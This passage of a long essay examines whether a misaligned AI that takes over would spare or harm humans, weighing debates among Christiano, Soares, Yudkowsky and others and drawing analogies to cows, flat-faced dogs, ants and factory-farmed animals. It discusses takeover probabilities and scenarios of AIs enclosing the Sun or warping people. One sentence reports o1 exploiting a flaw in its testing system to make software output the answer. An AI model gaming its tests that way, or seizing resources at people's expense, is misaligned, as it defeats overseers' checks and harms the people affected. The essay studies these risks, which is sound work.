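A reader who commented on the essay thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and gave an example of how slight concern might work. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit and using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion units, so the AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid it.

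But another participant in these debates pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If sparing people meant giving up a galaxy, this AI would lose 100 trillion units by sparing them and only 8 billion by killing them, so it would kill them. An AI that cares slightly about people therefore won't necessarily spend even a slight share of its resources on them. It is more likely to do so if it divides its resources among many separate values, as Christiano's picture of messy preferences suggests, or if each extra galaxy matters less to it than the last.

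None of these estimates measures suffering. Greenblatt does count someone as dead if an AI changes them without consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying. But Redwood Research describes an AI that boils the oceans and keeps people alive in a shelter because preserving the Earth would take more resources. Those people would count as survivors whatever life in the shelter was like. An AI that wants people to stay alive may value the human species without giving any weight to people's welfare, whereas kindness in Christiano's sense means giving people what they want.

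By November 2026 Christiano was calling the risk of a takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He said this at the start of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He also thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon afterwards. According to the article's subheading, he said AI will probably kill most of us, but the remarks quoted in the article don't go that far.

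A week later, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These are probabilities of a takeover, so they neither replace nor confirm his 2023 estimate of how many people would die in one.

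### Spite and outcomes worse than death

One reader of the 2023 exchanges asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness might not devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. The reader thought it might be better, from a selfish point of view, if the AI killed everyone.

Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about people might conflict with those people's own preferences, and said his 50% estimate allowed for this. But he did not think that outcomes much worse than death were closely tied to misaligned AI, and was not even sure misalignment made s-risks more likely. He argued that human evolution selected for spite much more strongly than AI training does, and he could not see what an AI would gain from spite during training. If an AI made threats, he expected them to be a calculated means to an end rather than a learned instinct.

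The reader suggested that spite might arise if developers trained AIs to compete with one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. A calculated threat could also cause terrible suffering if the AI carried it out. Still, Christiano gives a reasonable argument against expecting ordinary training to produce a negative welfare weight, but it does not cover an accident like Tomasik's SignFlip, which needs no selection.

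It also doesn't cover the harm that comes from using others, since a farmer with no spite at all would not give his hens any more space. Christiano's remark about s-risks is also consistent with a lot of suffering under an AI that does exactly what its owners want.

Christiano acknowledges that when an AI has little to gain or lose by sparing people, even a tiny preference can determine what happens to them. That preference might be kindness, but it might also be a wish to keep a few thousand people on display.

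### What slight kindness has done for cows

The cow is a strange example of a protected animal, since people farm cattle in large numbers. Christiano allows for this by saying that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something, but that exception covers most of what people do to cattle.

Let *k* be the share of its resources that an agent will give up out of kindness, and let *p* be the share it would have to give up, including any lost benefits, to give weaker beings what they want. Kindness is enough to get them what they want when *k* is greater than *p*. For an AI with no use for people, Christiano puts *p* at a billionth or less, so a *k* of one millionth is more than enough. For cattle, *p* includes the value of all the beef and milk people would have to do without. If beef and milk made up a thousandth of the world economy, *p* would be a thousand times a *k* of one millionth.

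An agent that cannot afford everything the animals want might still buy them some improvements, but a millionth does not buy much. Spread over the roughly 70 billion land animals that people killed for meat in 2020, $100 million comes to about a seventh of a cent each. Christiano says people would spend much more than a millionth, and he may well be right, but they would have to spend vastly more to make much difference to an animal whose body or milk they wanted.

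Another participant in the debate similarly objected that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on getting meat, cheese and eggs, so a small amount of kindness in an AI would help people only if the AI's other goals did not outweigh it. A different commenter hated factory farming and would have given up a large fraction of their resources to end it, but would not have minded a future with no chickens. Even people who care unusually strongly about how animals live may not care whether the animals exist.

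Christiano's argument applies better to the ant than to the cow. A builder who would gain almost nothing by destroying an anthill might move the fence a few inches to spare it. The earlier model left this case out because its agent decided only whether to keep animals, not what to do about animals already in its way. A small welfare weight can save the lives of existing beings that the agent has no use for, but it may bring only slightly better housing to those the agent does use.

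In Soares's example, the horses that remained once people no longer needed them for transport depended on people's affection. That affection can mean valuing horses as a kind, caring about their welfare, or both. An AI that used people at first and later found better workers might leave people in a similar position, but it would also have to decide what to do with those already alive.

### Whether kindness would survive reflection

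Soares's main reply to Christiano is that caring about weaker beings can take many forms, a lot of them harmful to those beings. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has a different doubt, which is that an AI might start with something like human kindness and then lose it, or change it beyond recognition, as it became more intelligent and thought harder about what it valued.

Habryka compares kindness to existing beings with our ancestors' concern for the gods in the sky and the spirits that made plants grow. That concern no longer applied to anything once people understood the world differently, though they never decided to be cruel to the spirits. An AI might likewise conclude that "what humans want" is a confused idea. It might also see no reason to favour the people who happen to be alive over all the minds it could create instead. Habryka thinks he would more likely than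 not reach this second conclusion himself.

Greenblatt took this to imply that people, after long reflection, would choose human extinction to free resources for something else, which he found implausible. He might accept his own death if his more reflective self judged that the resources had a better use. But he expected to want to preserve anyone who objected to dying, and he thought most people and most aliens would too. He also expected many agents to make binding agreements before they finished reflecting, so that their earlier values would still have influence.

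Habryka replied that this missed his point, because he doubted that the ordinary notion of a preference was clear enough to support such predictions. Another participant argued that a mind with any kindness would not choose a way of reflecting that led to conclusions it would find horrifying. Habryka agreed that the process would not seem horrifying to the AI, but said it might still horrify us. He gave the example of people in his own circles who have reasoned their way to a strict utilitarianism, which they sincerely endorse and he finds deeply horrifying.

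How people treat animals today is weak evidence about whether kindness survives long reflection, because nobody has reflected for long enough. Christiano did not believe that people would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing beings if they had enough time to think. Even if they did, a millionth of resources devoted to kindness would shrink only to 1/100,000,000, which is still ten times the largest share he estimates would be needed to spare humans. Habryka's objection therefore requires kindness towards existing people to disappear almost completely. If it did, those people would probably die, and the AI might replace them with minds it preferred. Whether this caused much suffering would depend on what the new minds were like.

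### Whether kindness would survive competition

A kind AI might also lose out to less kind ones. If many AIs compete for resources and build successors, those best at gaining resources will tend to spread, and after enough generations any concern that slows them down may disappear. On this view, a little kindness helps people only if early AIs have it and learn to cooperate before competition removes it.

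Greenblatt replies that an AI can care slightly about people and still do whatever it takes to stay powerful, then act on that concern later. Christiano adds that spending a millionth of one's resources on kindness is hardly a handicap. Suppose a kind AI gives up a millionth of its resources each time its industry doubles in size, while its rivals give up nothing. After 1,000 doublings, its industry would still be 99.9% as large as theirs.

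The result changes if protecting people takes a large share of an AI's resources. An AI that had to give up a tenth of its resources at every doubling would be only about 0.5% as large as its rivals after 50 doublings. Greenblatt accepts that this could happen in an all-out race. If the AIs produced so much heat that the oceans boiled, keeping people alive would require huge shelters, which an AI willing to use only a millionth or a billionth of its resources might be unable to build. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would cooperate before the race went that far.

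## The case that concern must take the right form to help at all

Soares's main reply to Christiano is that caring about weaker beings can take many forms, and Yudkowsky agrees. Both think an AI is unlikely to care about people at all, and that even if it did, most ways of caring would not give people a future worth having.

### An AI that takes the sunlight

In Soares's scenario, an indifferent AI burns living things for fuel and encloses the Sun, and everyone dies as a side effect. He recalls a calculation, which he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on it for a day. A reader objected that life took a long time to store that energy, so the AI could burn it only once. Soares thinks once is enough, because the AI can take the sunlight as well, and an early burst of energy would let its probes reach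 more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that an AI would not spare us just because the Earth needs so little of the Sun's light. The Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light, so an AI with a shell around the Sun would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but has no reason to give.

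This amount falls within Christiano's range, so he and Yudkowsky roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth, but disagree about whether it would want to do so.

Even an AI that wanted people alive might not leave the hole that lets sunlight through to the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the AI could keep the rest.

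He also doesn't think people could buy their sunlight. Their work might be worth less to the AI than the sunlight they live on, even though a productive country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and some were sent to glue factories.

An easygoing AI might be content with a few solar panels. Yudkowsky expects companies to build more persistent AIs, because persistence solves hard problems and makes money. He gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a piece of software. The software failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started the software and made it output the answer.

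In one calculation from these debates, an AI takes roughly 30 years to build a shell of mirrors that blocks Earth's sunlight. The sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years, and most of the darkening comes in the last two or three. The land then freezes within months, although the oceans take centuries. Unless the AI killed people sooner, they would die of cold and hunger.

This suffering, which the earlier model leaves out, would be terrible, but it would end. Suppose that all 8 billion people suffered for a year before dying. An AI that kept 8 million people in equal misery would cause as much suffering in 1,000 years, and it could continue for much longer.

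### What a little care might be for

Soares and Yudkowsky discuss whether an AI might care slightly about humans in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. Most of the page is about how badly this could go.

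The AI might grant any wish that fits within a fixed energy budget. Humanity would then end the first time someone wished for its destruction. If the AI kept people apart so they couldn't kill one another, all but the most careful would still ruin their own minds or lives with foolish wishes. Or it might build a small, habitable world and satisfy every preference people have, including spiteful and vengeful ones, which would fill that world with pain and cruelty.

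An AI that wanted to preserve people could go wrong in other ways. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. To save matter, it might scan everyone's brain and leave the copies unsupervised in a simulation, where the first few to master the system would rule the rest until the stars died out. It might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

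Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference, or keep it once it began to modify itself. They also note that an AI that absorbed a little of every idea it read about, without favouring the ones people like, would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven.

They judge each outcome by whether people flourish, which is a much more demanding test than whether people suffer. Sudden annihilation and a paradise for worms both fail it, though neither need involve much human suffering. Yudkowsky gave another example in 2009, in which an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would make people live the same best day over and over, which would waste most of the universe's potential but would presumably be quite pleasant for them.

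The vengeful world and the simulated dictatorship are different, because both could contain enormous suffering. The vengeful world is a particular problem for Christiano's measure of kindness, because an AI that helped people take revenge would be giving some of them what they want. An agent that gave weight to welfare would have to count the victims' pain against this world.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that a small preference would remain undistorted among an AI's other goals. They imagine an AI with something like curiosity and something like a conservationist's wish to preserve humanity. It might devote most of its resources to its strange curiosity and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its tastes.

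People might treat nature in the same way. Conservationists with unlimited technology might well remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that torment their hosts. If they let flesh-eating larvae survive, they would probably want the larvae to inject an anaesthetic before feeding. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this to argue that people's wish to preserve nature would not, in the end, preserve it as it is.

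That seems right, but these edits would reduce suffering. A host that no longer feels itself being eaten is better off, and so is a child who doesn't die of malaria. People would make these changes because they give the victims' welfare some weight. Editing would make people suffer only if the AI pursued another aim, such as a preferred look or more convenient behaviour, and gave too little weight to how the change felt. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, an AI with other aims would have little reason to leave people as they are.

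### Whether a kind agent would ask first

In 2023 Soares told Christiano that he did not believe people were even slightly kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. A giver may therefore spend even a tiny budget for kindness on something he likes better than giving the recipients what they want. Soares guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship rather than grant its wishes. An agent that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences faces a similar problem, because it has to decide whether the baby should grow up.

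Christiano thought this made kindness sound stranger than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone who dislikes the help, they try something else. A few utilitarians who had not thought hard enough might "help" people in a way that most would find as bad as murder, but he considered this unusual. He thought most of us would first ask the people we meant to help, and would leave them alive on learning that they did not want to be murdered.

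Soares worried about a subtler failure, in which people might agree to every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, because their preferences are not very consistent. For example, many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them for ever if they had the power. He thought that to avoid this, an AI would have to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He was much more sceptical that an AI would care about that than about satisfying preferences in some looser sense.

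Christiano replied that an agent doesn't need to go that far to avoid killing everyone. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that people had no reason to kill, with preferences about as coherent as ours and the ability to express them clearly. He argued that respecting such creatures usually involves respecting their autonomy. Another participant added that someone afraid of ruining an alien civilisation could leave it alone.

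After the exchange, Soares said he was updating "somewhat" towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He thought this outcome might plausibly have a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 if preferences about existing beings are a common result of training, but he was not sure where he would end up. He had not tried to quantify his original view that nearly all forms of caring lead to human deaths, and didn't know whether he would go above 90%.

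This concession is reassuring about human survival, but not necessarily about suffering. An indifferent AI would kill people, whereas one that warps them has a reason to keep them alive. Neither Soares nor Christiano estimated what a warped person's life would be like. One reader expected the altered humans to still be people in the ways that mattered. Another pointed out that people do a lot to protect endangered species but almost nothing to give the individual animals what they want, which means people value the species without giving much weight to its members' welfare.

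*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder possibility. If an AI endorsed human welfare at least slightly, people might live as well as a fairly small amount of resources allowed, but never again have any say over the rest of the universe.

Christiano's answer is convincing for agents that want to know whether their help is welcome. But he did not show how often training would produce such an AI, and Soares did not show that it would be rare. Animals are a harder test than Christiano's imagined species, because nobody can ask a fish about its future, whereas an AI could ask us about ours.

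### Dogs bred for their looks

Dogs are a real case of editing by owners who care. People have changed dogs' bodies over many generations, and they also spend a great deal on their dogs.

The economist Tyler Cowen draws an optimistic lesson from this in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023). ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) He mentions the clothes, toys and advanced surgery that people buy for their dogs. Dogs won this support by being friendly. People helped the friendly ones to breed, and mostly put the nastier ones down or kept them away from children. Dogs as a group did well, even though owners had many of them spayed. Cowen thinks chatbots might follow the same path, since people will recommend the ones they like. He also asks why so many writers assume that people and AI would have nothing to gain from trade.

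In Cowen's comparison, the AI is the dog and people are the owners. If an AI became the owner instead, people would be in the position of an animal whose body someone else designs.

Flat-faced dogs show how this can go wrong. Many have brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), a chronic disease in which narrow nostrils, a thick soft palate or other obstructions make breathing difficult. It can interfere with exercise and sleep, and make heat hard to bear. In severe cases a dog may collapse or die.

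Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, examined 898 dogs of 14 breeds in the UK. They listened to each dog's breathing before and after a three-minute run and graded it from 0 to 3. Grade 0 meant no abnormal noise or difficulty, grade 1 meant noise audible only through a stethoscope, grade 2 meant noise audible without one, and grade 3 meant the dog could not exercise or was struggling to breathe. Only grades 2 and 3 count as clinically significant.

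Only 10.9% of the Pekingese and 17.4% of the Japanese Chins were at grade 0. A 2016 study had found 7% of Pugs, 10% of French Bulldogs and 10.9% of Bulldogs at that grade. By contrast, none of the Maltese or Pomeranians had clinically significant disease, and at least three-quarters of the Boxers and Chihuahuas were free of it. Tomlinson and colleagues excluded dogs that had already had airway surgery, so they probably missed some of the worst cases.

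*Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* reports more encouraging results. Of 810 dogs, 77% had no clinically significant signs, although 46% of the dogs whose nostrils the examiners graded had moderately or severely narrow ones. However, these dogs were being tested for breeding, and owners may be less likely to enter a dog that is obviously ill.

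Estimates of how long such dogs live vary a lot. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* gives a life expectancy at birth in the UK of 4.5 years for French Bulldogs, 7.4 for English Bulldogs and 12.7 for Jack Russell Terriers. In *Author Correction*, which amends their study of dog longevity, McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024) give a median lifespan of 9.8 years for both kinds of bulldog, 11.6 for Pugs and 13.1 for Labradors. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, a survey of 574 dogs, gives a median of 8.3 years.

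A surge in popularity may explain part of the difference. *The epidemiology of upper respiratory tract disorders*, which uses data on insured Swedish dogs, points out that a newly fashionable breed contains few old animals, which lowers the typical age at diagnosis. This could also lower the typical age at death, because if most French Bulldogs are under five, few can have died at ten. The figure of 4.5 years is therefore probably too low, but French Bulldogs die young compared with other breeds in all three sets of figures.

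Flat-faced dogs also tend to be ill more often. According to the review *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’*, vets diagnose 24% more disorders a year in them than in crossbreeds, after allowing for differences in weight, sex, neutering and insurance. Flat-faced dogs were more prone than other dogs to eight of the 30 most common disorders and less prone to two, with no significant difference for the other 20.

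Owners who pay for airway surgery clearly give their dogs' welfare some weight, but the surgery repairs a body that people bred for its looks. Some dogs need treatment before they are a year old. Caring owners may also fail to recognize a Pug's snorting as a problem, and so leave it untreated, because, as Tomlinson and colleagues observe, people have come to see the signs of BOAS as normal for the breed.

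This supports Soares and Yudkowsky's claim about editing, since people have reshaped an animal in ways that make it ill despite feeling real affection for it and spending money on it. This also qualifies Cowen's optimism, because French Bulldogs are extremely popular, but popularity doesn't ensure that a dog can breathe properly.

The affection still helps, though. A breeder who wanted flat faces and cared nothing about health would have no reason to test dogs' breathing, and an owner with no concern would not pay for surgery. The harm comes from valuing the look, and concern for the dogs' welfare reduces it. Some improvements might not require giving up the look. Tomlinson and colleagues found that excess weight, narrow nostrils and a shorter muzzle were all associated with brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), but together accounted for only 20% of the variation. King Charles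 Spaniels had less BOAS than their extremely flat faces would suggest. If the links are causal, keeping dogs slim and breeding from those with open nostrils could prevent some of the disease.

These studies measure disease and death rather than overall quality of life, and a dog that breathes noisily may still enjoy most of its days. But even a healthy pet has lost something. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026) contrasts two happy, well-fed pet dogs that do no work with their wolf ancestors, which hunted and took risks. Someone might refuse to be even the kindest owner's pet, but they would be objecting to a loss of freedom, not to suffering.

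### Ants in charge of people

An owner can see a Pug gasping after a run, but some options may be so far beyond the weaker party's understanding that nobody can ask its opinion of them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a thought experiment in which ants have somehow made humans serve ants' interests, as ants understand them. It is told through seven imaginary memoirs by the humans.

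In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the anteaters next to ant colonies so that they can kill them at the last moment. Sometimes they are too slow, and the anteater eats a lot of ants first. Conitzer thinks the ants would consider this worse than having no humans at all, if they could understand it. But the ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have ruled out farms in advance.

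Restricting the humans to things that ants understand creates another problem, because a rule strict enough to rule out anteater farms also rules out medicine. In one memoir the humans study fungal disease in their spare time but still act only on the old tasks. In another they are allowed only to give the ants information, and they find infection impossible to explain. In a third they can steer infected ants away from the colony, since an ant can recognise being steered, but they aren't allowed to use an antifungal. The colonies collapse in all three memoirs.

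The last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they treat the anthill as sacred and settle other planets to protect it, but they never offer the ants a life elsewhere because that would change the anthill. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer is not sure the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them.

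This limits Christiano's answer about consulting those being helped. People can ask one another about any option that both sides understand, but the ants cannot object to an anteater farm or ask for an antifungal. Still, badly aimed concern in these stories usually helps too little rather than making things worse. In the memoirs where the colonies collapse, the fungus or infection would presumably have killed the ants even without humans. Only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off, and the humans there enjoy killing the ants' enemies more than they value the ants' safety.

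The farms also harm the anteaters, which the humans breed in huge numbers to kill. Conitzer tells the story from the ants' side and doesn't dwell on this, but a count of total suffering would have to include it. An AI devoted to people could likewise create other minds to serve that devotion, and those minds might suffer even if people did not.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is strained, since ants did not build us and humans and ants both evolved. It also assumes an AI that exceeds people in intelligence by as much as people exceed ants. If the AI were only somewhat more intelligent than people, it might be able to explain its options, and people could still give useful input on its decisions. Conitzer doubts that people can be confident of understanding everything important, however much help they get. He points to quantum physics, which physicists developed a century ago and is still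 counterintuitive.

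## How much suffering farming causes the animals it needs

Conitzer's anteater farms are hypothetical, but real farms hold hundreds of billions of animals. Farming is the clearest case of humans using animals, so it should show how much an agent harms beings it needs, and how much that harm shrinks when the agent starts to care about them.

### How many animals people kill

Countries reported killing 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. That was about 1.6 billion (1.85%) more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. DiGiovanni's figure of about 70 billion for 2020 is roughly the number of chickens alone, and the newer total also includes 4.2 billion ducks.

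The FAO counts these animals individually, although some countries don't report every species. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains that the count omits animals that die on the farm from disease or accidents. Its *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* adds that the count also omits the male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay. The European Union's egg industry kills around 330 million of these chicks a year, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

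The FAO reports farmed fish only by weight. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, therefore divided each country's output of each species by the typical weight of a fish at slaughter. For instance, 1,000 tonnes of a fish killed at between half a kilogram and one kilogram is between one and two million fish. Mood and colleagues found typical weights for 91 species, which made up 81% of the tonnage, and estimated weights for the rest from related fish. Their estimate for 2019 was 124 billion fish. Fishcount, the project Mood works for, has since published figures for 2022 and uses a similar method for crustaceans.

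| Animals | Year | Killed for food | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion | – |
| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion | 86–181 billion |
| Farmed crustaceans | 2022 | 630 billion | 310–950 billion |

Together, these come to about 480 billion to 1.2 trillion animals a year. Shrimp and prawns account for most of the uncertainty, and Fishcount puts their number at 230 to 780 billion. Romero Waldhorn and Autric (2022), in *Shrimp*, reached a narrower range of 300 to 620 billion for 2020, with an average of 440 billion. They ran a simulation using many random combinations of plausible weights, instead of adding up all the lowest values and then all the highest.

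Whether shrimp can suffer is still an open question, according to *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*, although British law recognises them as sentient. If no crustacean can suffer, the relevant total drops to about 220 billion animals, more than half of them fish. The evidence that fish can suffer is stronger, but farmers kill most of them without stunning, by leaving them to suffocate in air or icy slurry. Mood and colleagues found that at least 70% of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter.

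A count of deaths also doesn't show how long each animal lived. People killed 70.8 billion chickens for meat in 2020, but only 33.1 billion chickens were alive at any time, because most meat chickens live for about six weeks. Romero Waldhorn and Autric also convert shrimp deaths into the number alive at any time. Farmers killed about 360 billion whiteleg shrimp, the most common farmed species, after an average life of 150 days, so about 360 × 150/366, or 150 billion, were alive at once. Adding the other species and the shrimp that die early brings the figure to 230 billion, about seven times the number of chickens.

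### Why a profitable animal can be in pain

A farmer who doesn't care about animals' welfare will still spend money on it when that is profitable, for example to prevent illness and deaths that would reduce egg production. But maximizing profit from the whole barn can mean keeping hens in conditions where each lays fewer eggs than she could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eggs sell for 10 cents each and a hen costs $20 a year to keep.

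| Hens in the barn | Eggs per hen | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 15,000 | 270 | $405,000 | $300,000 | $105,000 |
| 20,000 | 240 | $480,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |

The farmer won't put 20,000 hens in this barn, because the extra eggs would not cover the cost of the extra hens. So the hens get some space for purely commercial reasons. If the farmer kept only 10,000, they would have more space and each would lay 30 more eggs a year, but profit would fall by $5,000. The farmer improves the hens' welfare only as far as it raises profit, which may be far short of what they need.

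Hurting an animal sometimes raises output directly. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how shrimp farmers cut off the eyestalks of breeding females because the resulting change in hormones makes the females produce more eggs.

Breeding causes much of the harm to chickens. Meat chickens, or broilers, now grow several times as fast as they did in the 1950s. Zuidhof and colleagues showed this in 2014 by raising a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds 4.2. Fast growth saves feed and barn space, but it strains the legs and heart. When Knowles and colleagues watched 51,000 British broilers walk, at an average age of 40 days, 27.6% moved poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled the worst cases.

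Lameness and heart failure also cost farmers money, but less than slower growth would, because a broiler only has to live a few weeks. Broilers' parents carry the same genes but have to live much longer. They would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted, so farmers restrict their feed, which leaves them chronically hungry.

Breeders have also selected hens to start laying early, lay often and continue for longer. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how much pain animals experience, attributes a high rate of bone and metabolic disorders to this selection combined with extreme confinement. Some of the calcium in eggshells comes from the hen's skeleton. Many hens break the keel, the ridge of bone along the breast, and can keep laying afterwards. Hens in bare cages also cannot nest, perch or spread their wings properly. A farmer who gives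 no weight to the hens' welfare would care about these harms only if they reduced the number of eggs.

### Measuring pain in hours

The Institute lists the main harms in an animal's life, such as a broken keel or having nowhere to nest. For each one, researchers use published studies to estimate how many animals it affects and how long it lasts. They divide that time among four levels of pain. Annoying pain is easy to ignore, while hurtful pain interferes with what the animal is doing but does not stop it. Disabling pain dominates the animal's attention and prevents most enjoyment, and excruciating pain is unbearable even for a short time.

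For example, the Institute estimates that a caged hen with keel fractures spends about 159 hours in disabling pain because of them. Many hens have no fractures, so the average over all caged hens is 63 hours. The total for a typical hen is the sum of these averages for every problem.

*Quantifying animal suffering*, which summarises this work, estimates that a hen in a bare cage experiences at least 3 minutes of excruciating pain and 431 hours of disabling pain over her life. Another summary, *Improving hen welfare*, gives the reductions in pain for a cage-free hen in hours and as percentages. Dividing the hours by the percentages gives the remaining totals in the table.

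| Level of pain | Hen in a bare cage | Cage-free hen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 20% |
| Disabling | 431 hours | 156 hours | 64% |
| Hurtful | about 4,060 hours | about 1,750 hours | 57% |
| Annoying | about 6,730 hours | about 2,090 hours | 69% |

To combine these hours into one number, we have to decide how much worse each level of pain is than the one below it. Suppose an hour of disabling pain is as bad as ten hours of hurtful pain, and an hour of hurtful pain is as bad as ten of annoying pain. If we leave out the few minutes of excruciating pain, the caged hen's life then contains the equivalent of about 9,000 hours of hurtful pain and the cage-free hen's about 3,500, which is 61% less.

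These weights are guesses, but the cage-free hen suffers less at every level of pain, so no choice of weights can reverse the result. The overall reduction must be between 20% and 69%. It is near 20% only if a minute of excruciating pain outweighs days of any lesser pain. Anyone who holds that view should also be less confident that cage-free hens are better off, because the 36-second difference in excruciating pain is within the Institute's margin of error.

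The input numbers are a bigger worry, because they depend on judgements about how a hen feels, and researchers might judge differently. Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested this by having three animal welfare scientists redo four of the Institute's estimates for chickens. The Institute's figures were consistently on the cautious side, which suggests that it isn't exaggerating, at least by the standards of others in the field.

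Hens in cage-free barns can break bones when they fly between perches, and in large flocks they peck and injure one another. Some studies have found lower death rates in cages. The Institute took its injury rates from commercial farms, so its estimates should include much of this harm, but a badly run barn could be far worse than the average. Hours of pain from different causes can also overlap, so the total may count the same hour twice. The method measures only pain, so it leaves out any pleasure hens get from activities such as dust bathing.

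*Improving hen welfare* makes a similar comparison for broilers raised under the European Chicken Commitment, a voluntary standard that commits companies to more space and slower-growing breeds. It reports that a bird under this standard has 32 fewer hours of disabling pain and 78 fewer hours of hurtful pain than a conventional broiler, but 15 more hours of annoying pain, presumably because it lives longer. The slower-growing bird is better off unless mild pain counts for more than severe pain.

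ScienceBlog's *Preventing Hours of Pain in Chickens* describes a later study by the Institute and other researchers, which estimated that slower growth spares each bird 15 to 100 hours of intense pain and costs about $1 more per kilogram of meat. If each bird yields two kilograms, that is between 2 and 13 cents per hour of pain avoided. The article's headline price of less than a hundredth of a cent uses carbon prices as its benchmark, so it seems to cover the climate cost of slower growth rather than what shoppers would pay. Most shoppers don't pay even 13 cents, which is a small price for sparing an animal an hour of intense pain.

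### What people say about farming and what they buy

Yet most people say they object to cruel farming. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters backed Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, and 78% had supported a similar measure in Massachusetts. Farm Sanctuary's *Don't Let Factory Farms Silence Voters* reports that eight in ten American voters support such bans, though Farm Sanctuary campaigns for them and does not name the survey. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social change, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming.

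In the same poll, 75% said they usually bought products from animals that farmers had treated humanely. The Sentience Institute estimates that about 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms. If that is even roughly right, what these people said can't be true. People have also been eating far more of the animals that fare worst. According to Sentient Media, chicken consumption per person rose from 2.86 kilograms a year in 1961 to 16.96 in 2022. At two kilograms a bird, that increase is about seven more chickens per person every year.

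Some of the gap between what people tell pollsters and what they buy has innocent explanations. Shoppers can't see how a chicken lived, and labels are often vague. One person who pays extra also changes very little, whereas a ballot measure that passes changes the whole market and makes everyone share the cost. A person might therefore sincerely vote for cage-free eggs in November and buy the cheapest eggs until the law takes effect. But some people may also tell pollsters they care more than they do, because it is easy to say.

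Psychologists call the tension between liking animals and eating them the "meat paradox". In a 2010 experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, participants ate either dried beef or cashew nuts, supposedly as part of a study of consumer tastes. Those who had eaten the beef then felt obliged to show moral concern for fewer animals, and rated a cow as less deserving of it, than those who had eaten the nuts.

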